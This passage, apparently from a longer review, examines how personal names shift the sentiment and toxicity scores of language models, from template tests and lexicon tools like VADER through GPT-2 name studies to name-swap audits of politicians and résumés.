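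These differences were consistent but small. Where one group had significantly higher scores, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for race and positivity it was nearer 0.01. But each figure for race compares the average of 20 names with the average of 20 others, so a few strongly negative names could go unnoticed. The 2019 test gives each name its own result. It also uses the kind of sentences a moderation system has to assess, unlike "I saw Amanda in the market".

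A more serious problem is that a template's exact wording can affect the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the seven emotional templates in 40 ways, keeping the meaning roughly the same. For example, they changed "The situation makes her feel sad" to "She is feeling sad due to the situation". They then tested one sentiment model for differences between men and women. In 13 of the 40 cases, the result differed from the original template's. A significant difference disappeared nine times, appeared three times, and reversed once.

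The verdict stayed the same in 27 cases, and a difference can lose statistical significance without changing much in size. But anyone who had used a single wording could not have known whether its verdict was stable. Seshadri and colleagues also reworded templates used to compare how a toxicity model treats words for social groups. The measure of how unevenly the model flagged harmless sentences about different groups fell by 25%, while the measure of how unevenly it missed toxic ones rose by 127%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reported findings consistent with these, using a wider set of models and more varied changes to the sentences.

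Templates can also produce a difference that has little to do with the word in the slot. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, openings like "The metalsmith said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In the large version, the average gap was 0.175. It was still 0.131 when they replaced the occupation with "person", so about three quarters of the apparent stereotype remained without an occupation. With openings based on Wikipedia sentences about occupations, the gap was only 0.038. The gap also depended on the template's wording, and was 0.266 with "drove because" but 0.006 with "wanted that".

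A good template can be better than a real comment because its text can settle the right answer, which random comments don't guarantee. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote such templates for *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. In one, financial disclosures reveal that X has undisclosed business ties, which is a conflict of interest whoever X is. The team used about 1,000 templates per task and compared the results with those from existing datasets of real text, in which they had masked the names and rewritten some sentences to remove other clues. In tests on large language models, the scores of individual people, parties, companies and news sources had correlations between 0.74 and 0.98 across the two kinds of text.

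High correlations mean that roughly the same names score well or badly in both kinds of text, although the effects could be larger in one than the other. The paper also warns that small changes of wording still affect its scores. But the comparison suggests that the main problem with the older templates was their small number. The 2019 test is fairly safe from that objection because it used 4,000 comments and found similar results in all four sources.

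### Where the sensitivity could come from

Outsiders can't look for the source of the associations in the 2019 test, because Prabhakaran and colleagues do not name their two models or describe the training data. They ask readers who want details to contact them. The associations may have come from labelled comments rather than news reports.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a simple system of their own in the 2018 contest. It learned only from the contest's labelled tweets and considered only which words occurred in them, so its scores show what labelled text does alone. The scores varied with gender but hardly with race. The differences between the two groups of names stayed within a span of 0.002, while the span for some contestants' systems was as wide as 0.15. Unlike most entries, the simple system gave slightly higher positivity scores for African American names.

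So the labelled tweets probably weren't the main source of the pattern in the other entries. Many contestants had added outside material, such as models trained on other tweets and lists of emotional words, and the racial difference may have come from that material. This fits the idea that models learn associations with names from large bodies of text. But the evidence is indirect, because the contestants also used different learning methods. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left the causes for later work. If the names were rare in the labelled tweets, the simple system could have learned almost nothing about them.

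Sensitivity can also arise without any training text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues applied the 2019 measures to popular sentiment and toxicity tools, swapping words for disabilities instead of names. They wrote ten templates, such as "I have a ... friend", and compared the scores with those of similar sentences that mentioned no group. Clinical terms, such as "depression" and "hearing loss", lowered VADER's scores by 0.25 on average. Everyday terms, such as "deaf" and "blind", lowered TextBlob's by 0.21. They found similar problems in real posts from Reddit and Twitter, and concluded that the models had learned these associations in training.

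That can't be right for VADER, which does not learn from text. Its developers state that the method "requires no training data". Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept about 7,500 of them. The program looks up the words of a sentence in this list and adjusts the total with a few rules. For example, "extremely good" scores higher than "good" (VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*). The drop of 0.25 must therefore come from the ratings and rules, most likely because people had rated words such as "depression" and "loss" as negative.

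TextBlob has two sentiment scorers, a classifier trained on film reviews and PatternAnalyzer, which is the default according to TextBlob's *Advanced Usage*. In *Counting Feeling*, Moro traced PatternAnalyzer's scores to a list of 2,918 words. The list's makers had mostly assigned the scores by hand or inferred them from related words. PatternAnalyzer averages the scores of the listed words it finds, and returns exactly 0.0 if it finds none.

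This default seems to explain the disability results. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" scored −0.50, so the whole difference comes from "blind". It also makes sense that clinical terms had no average effect on TextBlob's scores, because they are mostly nouns and, according to Moro, the makers of the list started from common adjectives in book reviews.

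These tools show that a large ScoreSens is possible without any learning from context. They don't explain the 2019 results well, because those models were neural networks and there is no reason for a list of emotional words to include Justin Timberlake. In VADER, a name has no rating of its own unless it is also a word on the list. VADER ignores capital letters when it looks words up, according to sentibank's *VADER*, a guide to the word list. The word "good" has a rating of 1.9, so the surname Good would presumably make VADER score a sentence as more positive, regardless of what newspapers had printed about the person.

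## What models represent and write when given only a name

The models in the 2019 test scored whole comments, so the effect of the name was mixed with that of the other words. Other researchers have studied the name alone, either by examining the vectors a model computes for it or by having the model write a text that begins with it.

### Reading a person's image from vectors

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, tried to use a language model's vectors to predict how good, powerful and active a person seems. They started with about 20,000 English words that people had rated on these three qualities. For each word, they ran film plot summaries through the model and averaged the vectors it gave the word. They used about 16,000 of the words to fit a formula that predicts the ratings from the vectors. On 2,000 held-back words, the formula's predictions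 of how good each word seems had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings when the vectors came from ELMo, and 0.83 when they came from BERT.

So the vectors carry sentiment, at least for ordinary words. When the researchers hid the word from BERT and left only the surrounding text, the correlation fell to 0.70. The lost correlation presumably came from what BERT had learned about the word in pretraining.

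They had reliable rankings of people only for power. They first tried to reproduce *Forbes* magazine's ranking of the 20 most powerful people of 2016, using news articles from that year. ELMo's scores correlated with the ranking at 0.51, but counting how often the articles mentioned each person did better, at 0.61.

The researchers then used articles about a sexual harassment allegation against the comedian Aziz Ansari. Human readers had ranked the people in the articles by how powerful they seemed, which gave 383 pairs. ELMo picked the higher-ranked person in 44.9% of the pairs and BERT in 41.8%, both worse than chance. Hiding the names from BERT raised its accuracy to 49.6%.

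Field and Tsvetkov suggest that the models' training text had presented men such as the film producer Harvey Weinstein as powerful, while these articles presented them as losing power. Hiding the word made predictions worse for ordinary words but better for these people, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't check how the training text portrayed these people, and the result concerns power, not sentiment.

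Their sentiment scores for film characters show how easily nearby events can distort a person's score. The Joker correctly had the lowest score in a summary of a Batman film. But the villain of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* scored surprisingly well, because the sentences about him contain harmless verbs such as "arrives". The method also often scored a character's death as a negative portrayal, even when a reader would feel sympathy. It would probably make the same mistake with Peter Lowe, the stabbing victim in the invented news story.

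For names of more than one word, the researchers kept only the vector of the first word, so Angela Merkel's scores came from "Angela". They warn that other people with the same first names may have affected the results.

### First names and their famous bearers

Shwartz and colleagues studied this problem directly in models from 2018 and 2019. They gave each model a famous person's first name, either alone or at the end of a short opening, and checked whether the likeliest next word was that person's surname. These are some of the results for GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2:

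| First name | Name alone | "A new report from CNN says that ..." | "A newly published biography of ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% |
| Marco | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 10.8% | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% |

"Trump" is a sensible guess for the word after "Donald" in text that mentions CNN, but much less so after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where GPT2-XL still gave it a probability of 34.1%. With the same opening, the model gave "Clinton" 46.5% after "Hillary" and "Sanders" 24.9% after "Bernie". These figures may understate how strongly a model links a first name to a famous person, because it can also treat "Donald" as Trump and continue with a verb.

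The results for Marco and Benjamin show that a model can interpret the same first name differently in different contexts. GPT2-XL associated "Marco" with a senator in a news report and with a medieval traveller in a biography. If one of these men had a terrible reputation, the name might seem negative in one kind of sentence but not in the other.

### What GPT-2 wrote after "Donald is a"

The team next had each model complete the sentence "[NAME] is a" 50 times for each of just over 200 first names. They then removed the name from each text and trained a simple classifier to tell from the remaining words which of two names had been removed. In GPT2-XL, the average name had an F1 score of 0.549, where 1 is perfect classification, while Donald scored 0.922 and Bernie 0.966. Virginia and Irma were also easy to recognise, probably because one is a state and the other was a hurricane, so a distinctive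 name isn't necessarily a negative one.

To measure negativity, they used a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. In GPT2-small, the average negative score was 0.339 across all names, with a standard deviation of 0.073. Donald's was 0.591, which is

(0.591 − 0.339)/0.073 ≈ 3.5

standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one name in 3,000 would be that high.

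However, each name's score is an average over only 50 texts. If the classifier scored most texts close to 0 or 1, chance would give the averages a standard deviation of about √(0.339 × 0.661/50) = 0.067, even if the model treated every name alike. That is close to the observed 0.073, so small differences between names may be due to chance. Donald's score is so high that chance is unlikely to explain it.

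Politicians' names were common at the top of the lists, but other names ranked high too. In GPT2-XL the most negative name was Alice, at 0.620, ahead of Donald at 0.546. The team repeated the experiment with shorter texts, longer texts and a different way of choosing each next word. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the original and repeated experiments produced sixteen lists of the ten most negative names. Hillary is on all sixteen, Donald on fourteen, Johnny on ten and Alice on seven.

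Alice and Johnny appear too often to be there by chance, but neither is the first name of anyone on the study's list of people in the news, so political fame can't be the whole explanation. Other negative contexts, such as crime stories or fiction, might explain these two names, but Shwartz and colleagues did not look for them.

A text can also score as negative without criticizing the person named. GPT2-small's most negative text about Bernie calls him a progressive who supports a $15 minimum wage, then moves on to Donald Trump's remarks about immigrants. Its most negative text about Hillary calls her "a most reckless candidate". Both kinds of text count equally towards a name's average, so the scores measure the tone of what the model writes after a name, not its attitude to the person.

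### How an ordinary person inherits a reputation

Grounding gives negative news about one person a route to everyone who shares the first name. Suppose that a model treats "Donald" as the famous Donald with probability g, and as nobody in particular the rest of the time. If its texts about the famous man have an average negative score of F, and its texts about an unknown person average O, then the average for the name is

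gF + (1 − g)O

This example uses invented values of F = 0.6 and O = 0.3, with the probability of "Trump" as a rough stand-in for g. After "my best friend", g is 0.34 and the average is 0.40. For the name alone, g is 0.71 and the average is 0.51. These averages are 0.10 and 0.21 higher than O, and nothing the friend has done accounts for the difference.

Fame dropped out of the earlier derivation for GloVe, which applies only to a name with one bearer. When many people share a name, fame matters because it raises g. In the media source that Shwartz and colleagues used, Donald Trump had 2.8 million mentions and Elizabeth Warren had about 58,000. Elizabeth is also a more common first name than Donald, so Warren accounts for a much smaller share of what people write about Elizabeths than Trump does of what they write about Donalds. Given "Elizabeth" alone, GPT2-XL did not predict any surname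 as the next word.

The team wrote 26 short reading tests about two people to see whether grounding affects other tasks. In one test, one person is good with technology and the other is a Luddite, and the model has to choose who is more likely to use a personal server for email. The answer should depend only on the descriptions, so the team counted how often swapping the names changed which description the model chose.

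Five models fine-tuned on a standard set of reading questions changed their answers in 7% to 16% of cases. One of them, RoBERTa-large, did so in 34.6% of cases for name pairs that included Hillary. The email question alludes to Hillary Clinton's private server, so a model can associate another Hillary with a specific story as well as with general negativity. Models fine-tuned on a different dataset, which contains many names used generically, changed their answers in at most 2.5% of cases, so later training can evidently suppress most of the effect.

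### Fiction, Wikipedia and the web

The models were trained on different kinds of text, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. If names get their associations from the training text, a model trained on novels should have few associations for the names of people in the news. The table gives the percentage of famous people whose surname was the model's most likely next word, averaged over the four openings.

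| Model | Main training text | People in the 2018 news | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% |
| TransformerXL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% |
| XLNet-large | Web | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT2-small | Web | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT2-XL | Web | 44.7% | 33.6% |

The model trained on fiction did worst on people in the news, and the one trained on Wikipedia did best on historical figures. The sentiment results are consistent with this, since Donald was among the ten most negative names in three of the four GPT-2 models in the main experiment and in none of the other four models.

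But model size also matters. The four GPT-2 models were trained on the same text, yet given only a first name, the smallest predicted the surnames of 22.5% of the people in the news and the largest predicted 50.7%. XLNet was also trained on web text, but it predicted fewer of these surnames than even the smallest GPT-2. Its collection of text was different from GPT-2's, and it was trained to predict words in many orders instead of only from left to right.

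TransformerXL may also have missed some names because its training text was too old, rather than because encyclopaedias differ from news. Its usual Wikipedia collection dates from 2016, while the list of people in the news is from 2018. Shwartz and colleagues conclude only that the kind of training text probably explains part of the difference, which seems right.

The model trained on fiction also shows that negative text doesn't necessarily make any particular name stand out. Its average negative score was 0.687, about twice GPT2-small's, so it wrote negatively about almost everyone. The claim about names depends on some names appearing in worse contexts than others, not on how negative the text is overall.

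### Comparing whole distributions of sentiment

A name's average score can hide large differences in what a model writes. Suppose a model writes four texts about each of two people. The texts about the first person all have a positivity score of 0.5, while those about the second score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but the model writes neutrally about the first person and either harshly or warmly about the second.

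Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used a measure that detects this, the Wasserstein-1 distance. To calculate it for two equally long lists of scores, sort both lists, pair the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and average the gaps. In the example every gap is 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. The general definition is

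W₁ = average over all cut-offs t from 0 to 1 of |P(S > t) − P(S′ > t)|

where S and S′ are the scores of random texts about the two people. In other words, for each possible cut-off between "positive" and "not positive", find the difference between the two shares of positive texts, and then average these differences. The distance has no sign, so it shows that a model treats two names differently but not which one it treats worse.

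The team trained one model on news and another on Wikipedia. They wrote ten openings, such as "The manager said [NAME] is a", and put each of 34 common first names into each opening. Each model generated 1,000 continuations of every resulting prompt. Because a sentiment classifier's scores may themselves depend on the name, the team used three classifiers, including one that only counts positive and negative opinion words and so has no associations with names.

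The texts about different names differed in sentiment. Across names, occupations and countries, these differences were usually larger for GPT-2 than for the two models the team had trained, one on news and one on Wikipedia. The team suggests that GPT-2's web training text may be the reason, but GPT-2 also had more than twice as many parameters as the news model and about six times as many as the Wikipedia model.

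They then tried to reduce the differences by training the model further with an added penalty. Whenever a name appeared in the training text, they swapped in another name and penalized the model for responding differently. One form of the penalty compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions of the text. Another compared only what a sentiment classifier extracted from those vectors, so the model could still treat the names differently in other respects.

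Both penalties brought the sentiment distributions for different names closer together, and stronger penalties generally did so more, but they could also make the model ignore the name. Without a penalty, 53.5% of the Wikipedia model's continuations mentioned the name. The strongest penalty on the vectors reduced this to 0.2%. A sentiment penalty with the same weight reduced it only to 49.0%, but one ten times as strong reduced it to 11.1%.

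Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, would not reveal this damage. It measures how badly a model predicts text, and it improved slightly, from 18.9 before the penalty to 18.6 after the strongest penalty on the vectors. Names are a small part of most text, so a model can predict well overall even if what it writes about a person is not specific to that person.

The penalties also provide little evidence about where the differences came from. They make a model respond similarly to different names, and would presumably work whether the differences came from crime reports or something else.

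### The choice of measure

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared a version of this distance with two other measures of bias. One counts correct answers to questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. The other uses a language model to judge how biased a set of answers is. They applied all three to the same five models, matching the number of test items and the groups as closely as they could.

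The models' rankings varied widely depending on the measure. The sentiment test for gender used 40 first names as well as words like "woman" and "guy". For gender, flan-t5-xl was the best of the five models according to the judge and the worst on sentiment distance. For nationality, the smaller of two Llama models came last on the questions, second with the judge and third on sentiment.

Some of this disagreement comes from errors in the measures. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, flan-t5-xl replied "They are competitive," and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. The judge gave only 5, a failing score, to a more careful Llama answer that mentioned social and historical causes. The judge was also one of the five models being tested. But the measures also test different things, and a model could avoid stereotypes in its answers while writing more warmly about some people than others. Five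 models are too few to show how common such reversals are, but the study is a good reason not to take a low score on any one measure as proof that names don't affect a model's output.

### Descriptions of public figures by later models

Unlike GPT-2, which could only continue a text, later chatbots can answer direct questions about a person. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used this ability to study 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked each model to "Tell me about" 3,991 political figures, in whichever of six languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

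American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more positive than xAI's Grok about people associated with progressive values and less positive about those associated with national sovereignty.

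The language of the question also mattered. We would expect this if the training text in each language portrays people differently, since a Russian question probably draws more on Russian text. But the results for people tagged as involved in corruption are harder to explain this way. Compared with other groups, they did better when the question was in Russian and worse when the model came from a Russian company. The team think companies' choices, such as which text to include and how to fine-tune the model, must also play a part. They did not try to identify the causes, because most companies had not published enough about how they built their models.

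Unlike the GPT-2 results, these come from full names, and the team checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to rule out confusion with someone else. A negative description of a corrupt politician may therefore be accurate. However, each model rated its own descriptions with the person identified, so a model with negative associations for that person might rate a neutral description as negative.

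*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the study's authors, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use the models.

Rozado (2025) tested both chatbots and base models, which have had only pretraining, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He had the models write about 290 public figures and used GPT-4o mini to label the sentiment toward each person. The chatbots wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures than right-of-centre ones. The base models leaned the same way but much less.

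The gap is smaller in base models, which suggests that later training adds to any sentiment learned from the pretraining text. But Rozado points out that base models often write incoherently, which makes bias harder to detect. A single model also supplied all the labels, so its own bias toward or against the politicians could have affected them.

A model may also decline to give an opinion. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers asked models to compare the candidates on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. GPT models refused most often and Gemini models least. A refusal hides any association the model has with a name, so comparing only the answers models give can be misleading.

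*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with ordinary names in which models chose which of two names should go with a sentence. The order of the names had the largest effect, with models 2.5 to 22 times more likely to choose the first name than the second. The gender and age that the names suggested had the next largest effects, followed by popularity and race. The analysis did not include how negative each name's contexts were, so those contexts could explain some of the remaining preference. Because the order effect is so large, researchers need to test each pair in both orders before attributing a model's choice to either name.

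## Swapping names in large language models

A model's negative description of a politician may be accurate, so in their 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the name. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative toward the person named. They did this in six languages, which gave 593,550 predictions for each of the 42 combinations of model and language, or nearly 25 million in total.

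The method resembles the 2019 test, but it measures sentiment toward the named person (target-oriented sentiment) instead of overall tone. The researchers tried to choose sentences whose wording alone determines that sentiment. For instance, "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is favourable to X, whoever X is. They rejected sentences that revealed the original person, such as one about Christine Lagarde as director of the IMF, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. A third of the sentences were positive, a third neutral and a third negative.

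At least one doubtful sentence remained in the test. It reports a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, and the test replaces Mussolini's name with others. A model could reasonably score that sentence differently with Stalin's name than with that of Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Some of the variation in scores between names may therefore be justified.

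### Measuring inconsistency

If a model ignored names, it would give a sentence the same label for all 1,319 politicians. The team measured departures from this with entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree and grows as they become more evenly mixed. For one sentence,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names that receive each of the three labels, and a label that no name receives adds nothing. Suppose that 90% of the names yield "neutral" and 10% yield "negative". Then

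H = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

An even split between two labels gives 1 bit, and an even split among all three gives about 1.58 bits. A model's inconsistency in one language is the average of H over the 450 sentences.

This number doesn't show whether the disagreement is positive or negative, since 10% "positive" would give the same 0.47. It also doesn't show which names cause the disagreement. Suppose that in each sentence, 132 names get "negative" and all the others get "neutral". The inconsistency is 0.47 whether those are the same 132 politicians every time or a different 132. But only the first case fits the claim that some names have become negative, because the same politicians are then at a serious and permanent disadvantage. In the second, everyone gets "negative" in about a tenth of the sentences. The averages for individual politicians and political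 groups are therefore more relevant to the claim.

### Politics, language and size

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent to some degree. On average, the models gave more positive labels to left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative labels to right-wing and far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

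In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini scored right-wing politicians significantly lower than far-right ones (p = 0.007), so the far right did not always score lowest. The study's appendix reports the same result for this model in English and Chinese, but the p-values for those two languages are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. This can happen because a weak model can make many mistakes that are unrelated to the name and hardly affect the comparison between politicians, while the fewer mistakes of a stronger model may depend more on who the person is. The researchers compared small and large versions of Llama and Qwen, and assumed that the two versions of each had learned from similar text. If so, the larger models learned more from it, perhaps including more about each politician's reputation.

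Aya-Expanse-32B was an exception to the pattern for languages, because its biases were also strong in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Its developers relied heavily on text translated from English and other widely used languages. We would expect this result if translation preserves English-language reputations, so Aya is some of the study's better evidence that training text matters. But it is only one model, and it also differs from the others in ways unrelated to translation.

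The team also compared the labels each pair of politicians received across all the sentences. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the Spanish and German socialist leaders Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz had a similarity of 0.92, and Joe Biden and Kamala Harris 0.90. The researchers conclude that the models represent real political affinities. The better evidence for this is that the politicians fell into two clusters, which the team describes as liberal democrats and possible authoritarians. High similarities alone are weak evidence, because a model that ignored names would give every pair a similarity of 1.

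### Individual politicians

Adolf Hitler had an average score of −0.81, Heinrich Himmler −0.55, the British far-right politician Nick Griffin −0.36, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest scores were much closer to zero, at +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who prosecuted the Mafia, and +0.13 for John F. Kennedy.

The prompt may have contributed to Le Pen's score. Before each sentence, the researchers showed the models nine labelled examples, and one of the three negative ones was about her. But such examples can't be the main cause of the political pattern. In a much larger audit in 2026, Elbouanani and colleagues tested 984 politicians on 16 models, and the pattern had the same direction whether or not the prompts included examples.

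The 2026 audit also standardized its sentiment scores, subtracting the average over all the names for each sentence and dividing by the standard deviation. Trump scored −0.87, the former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi −0.63 and Ardern +0.55. These scores are useful for ranking names, but they are a poor measure of how much a name affects sentiment because dividing by the standard deviation can make tiny differences look as large as big ones.

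Right-wing and far-right politicians together averaged only −0.052, and those from the left and centre averaged +0.040. Trump and Berlusconi score so far below the right's average that their scores must depend on more than their politics, as expected if a name's score depends on what people have written about that individual.

But the favourable scores are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim, that a name becomes negative merely by appearing near negative words. The Mafia murdered Falcone with a bomb, and an assassin shot Kennedy. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who survived a poisoning and died in prison, scored +0.50, the second-highest score the 2026 audit lists for a politician. Text about all three men must be full of violence, courts or prisons. For very famous people, these models seem to distinguish between what someone did and what others did to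 him, as a reader would between Alan Marsh and the man he stabbed. However, nobody has counted the words around these names in the models' training text, and admiring words may outnumber negative ones.

The 2026 audit also found that a name's score depends on the task. Israel scored above average on three tasks, with a mean of +0.149, but scored −0.427 on detecting breaches of international law. Financial companies scored well when models rated their products and badly when models looked for violations of regulations. The lowest-scoring companies included TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. The researchers suggest that widely reported controversies may explain the low scores, but a fixed amount of negativity attached to each name could not make the same name score high on one task and low on another.

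### Invented politicians

The 2025 team tested how much of the inconsistency came from what the models had learned about real politicians. They had GPT-4 invent a counterpart for each politician, with the same gender, birth year and country, then ran the sentences again with the invented names. The political pattern largely disappeared, inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly. The team therefore recommends replacing real names before using a model to classify sentiment. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by CEA-List, the French institute where the team works, reports that bias fell by half.

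Some inconsistency remained. The names of invented women averaged +0.03 and those of invented men −0.01, and the models tended to rate Russian and other non-Western names lower. The ten lowest-scoring names included three Vladimirs and two Borises.

Each invented name had only a small average effect, from −0.057 to +0.036, a span of 0.09. For real politicians the span was at least 0.95, or about 0.5 without Hitler and Himmler. Using invented names therefore reduced the consistent advantage or disadvantage of particular names to a fifth or less, while CEA-List reports only a halving. CEA-List doesn't specify what was halved, but the two results are compatible if it was inconsistency. Invented names would then still have changed the labels of individual sentences fairly often, but in different directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out over 450 sentences.

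Not all of the invented names were new. Boris Gromov, one of the lowest-scoring, is also the name of a Soviet general who later governed the Moscow region. The researchers acknowledge that they could have checked more carefully for politically charged names. A model may also associate "Vladimir" with a famous Russian.

The comparison makes it unlikely that gender, age or nationality explains most of the political pattern. Men made up 75% of the politicians and 90% of those on the far right, but if men score 0.04 lower than women, the extra 15 percentage points of men would lower the far right's average by only 0.006.

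The researchers conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias, but their evidence doesn't support such a specific claim. An invented politician has no party, and also no record, scandals or press coverage. Replacing a real name with an invented one removes all of these at once, so the researchers can't tell from the experiment which one mattered.

It can't separate them from fame either. The paper describes its choice of names as a way to control for popularity, among other things. According to its appendix, the team counted how often each politician appeared in CC-News, a large collection of news articles, and took the most-mentioned people of each political position in each country. They did not compare politicians' scores with their mention counts. Because nearly everyone in the study is well known, the results don't show whether more coverage makes a name's effect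 stronger.

### Training text or later training

Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible, because the pattern was so consistent across models. But the corpora were unavailable, and developers had trained all seven models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. If the people who wrote or rated the examples for this further training disliked the far right, the models could have learned the pattern during that training.

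The 2026 audit is some evidence against this explanation, because the base models it included already had the same pattern. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in models trained to follow instructions, so later training seems to have reduced it slightly. The researchers caution that later training can also add biases, and that their figure is only the net effect.

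Other measures of political bias give the opposite result. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses about political questions and found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left, although the measurements were often unstable. The chatbots in Rozado's study also favoured left-of-centre figures more than base models did. These findings are compatible with the audit's, because later training could make the opinions a model expresses more left-wing while also making its scores depend more on the rest of the sentence and less on the name.

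For a few models, researchers can examine the training text itself. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify each document's political leaning. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and one fine-tuning dataset had 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated with the models' answers at 0.88 on average.

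That correlation is of limited use because the pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so each model's answers would probably have matched the other models' training data almost as well as its own. The study also covers issues such as migration and welfare rather than names, and a document can support higher welfare spending without mentioning a politician.

A politician could also get a low score without any negative coverage, because a model might learn that a party is unpopular and apply this to everyone it associates with the party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that party labels have an effect of their own. It gave models real parliamentary motions and changed only the party that had supposedly proposed them. GPT-4o-mini was consistently more negative when the party was right-wing,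 in all three countries tested. Llama2-7B favoured every Spanish party, whatever its politics. Such an effect could lower the score of a little-known far-right politician, though it would not easily explain why Trump scores so far below the average for the right.

### Ordinary names

Most people a model might assess are not famous, so it can judge them only by their names and the text. Studies from 2026 tested ordinary names in several ways and got results that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict may come from differences in how much information the rest of the text gave the model.

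In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) gave four models plenty of information besides an applicant's name. The models scored applicants from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, such as applying for a scholarship or a business loan. The applicants had identical credentials except for their university, and were called John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan. Across 1,440 responses, Smith averaged 7.54, Rodriguez 7.61 and Al-Hassan 7.63. The largest gap was 0.094 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.204, so it was not statistically significant. Attending MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador raised the average score by 0.297 points.

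The two researchers infer that later training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name. Their data make any meaningful penalty for Omar Al-Hassan relative to John Smith unlikely in these scenarios. But they used only one man's name for each origin and did not test any model before its later training. The interval is also consistent with an advantage of 0.2 points for Al-Hassan, two thirds of the effect of the university.

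Résumés also contain plenty of information. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés, each matched to real job advertisements. They used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The average sentiment scores of the eight groups differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to +1.

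This measurement could hide an effect. VADER scored the summaries using a word list and rules that can miss subtle differences in wording, and almost all professional summaries are politely positive. Each group's average also combines 40 names, so a drop of 0.1 for one name would lower the average by only 0.0025.

The researchers did find less obvious differences in the fourth sentence. They measured how subjective it was and how much "agency" it gave the applicant, meaning whether it presented the person as taking initiative. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". For a Black man's name, it instead listed "staff management" and other areas of responsibility. The agency scores were 0.08 and 0.90, although a human reader might not notice much difference.

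Large changes like this were rare, and many were not caused by the name. The team ran every prompt twice with different random settings. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name had a large effect, rerunning the prompt with the same name also had a large effect. Names therefore mostly affected summaries that already varied between runs. But in the three open models, changing the name produced large differences more often than rerunning the prompt did. In GPT-4o-mini, changing the name had little effect beyond that of rerunning the prompt.

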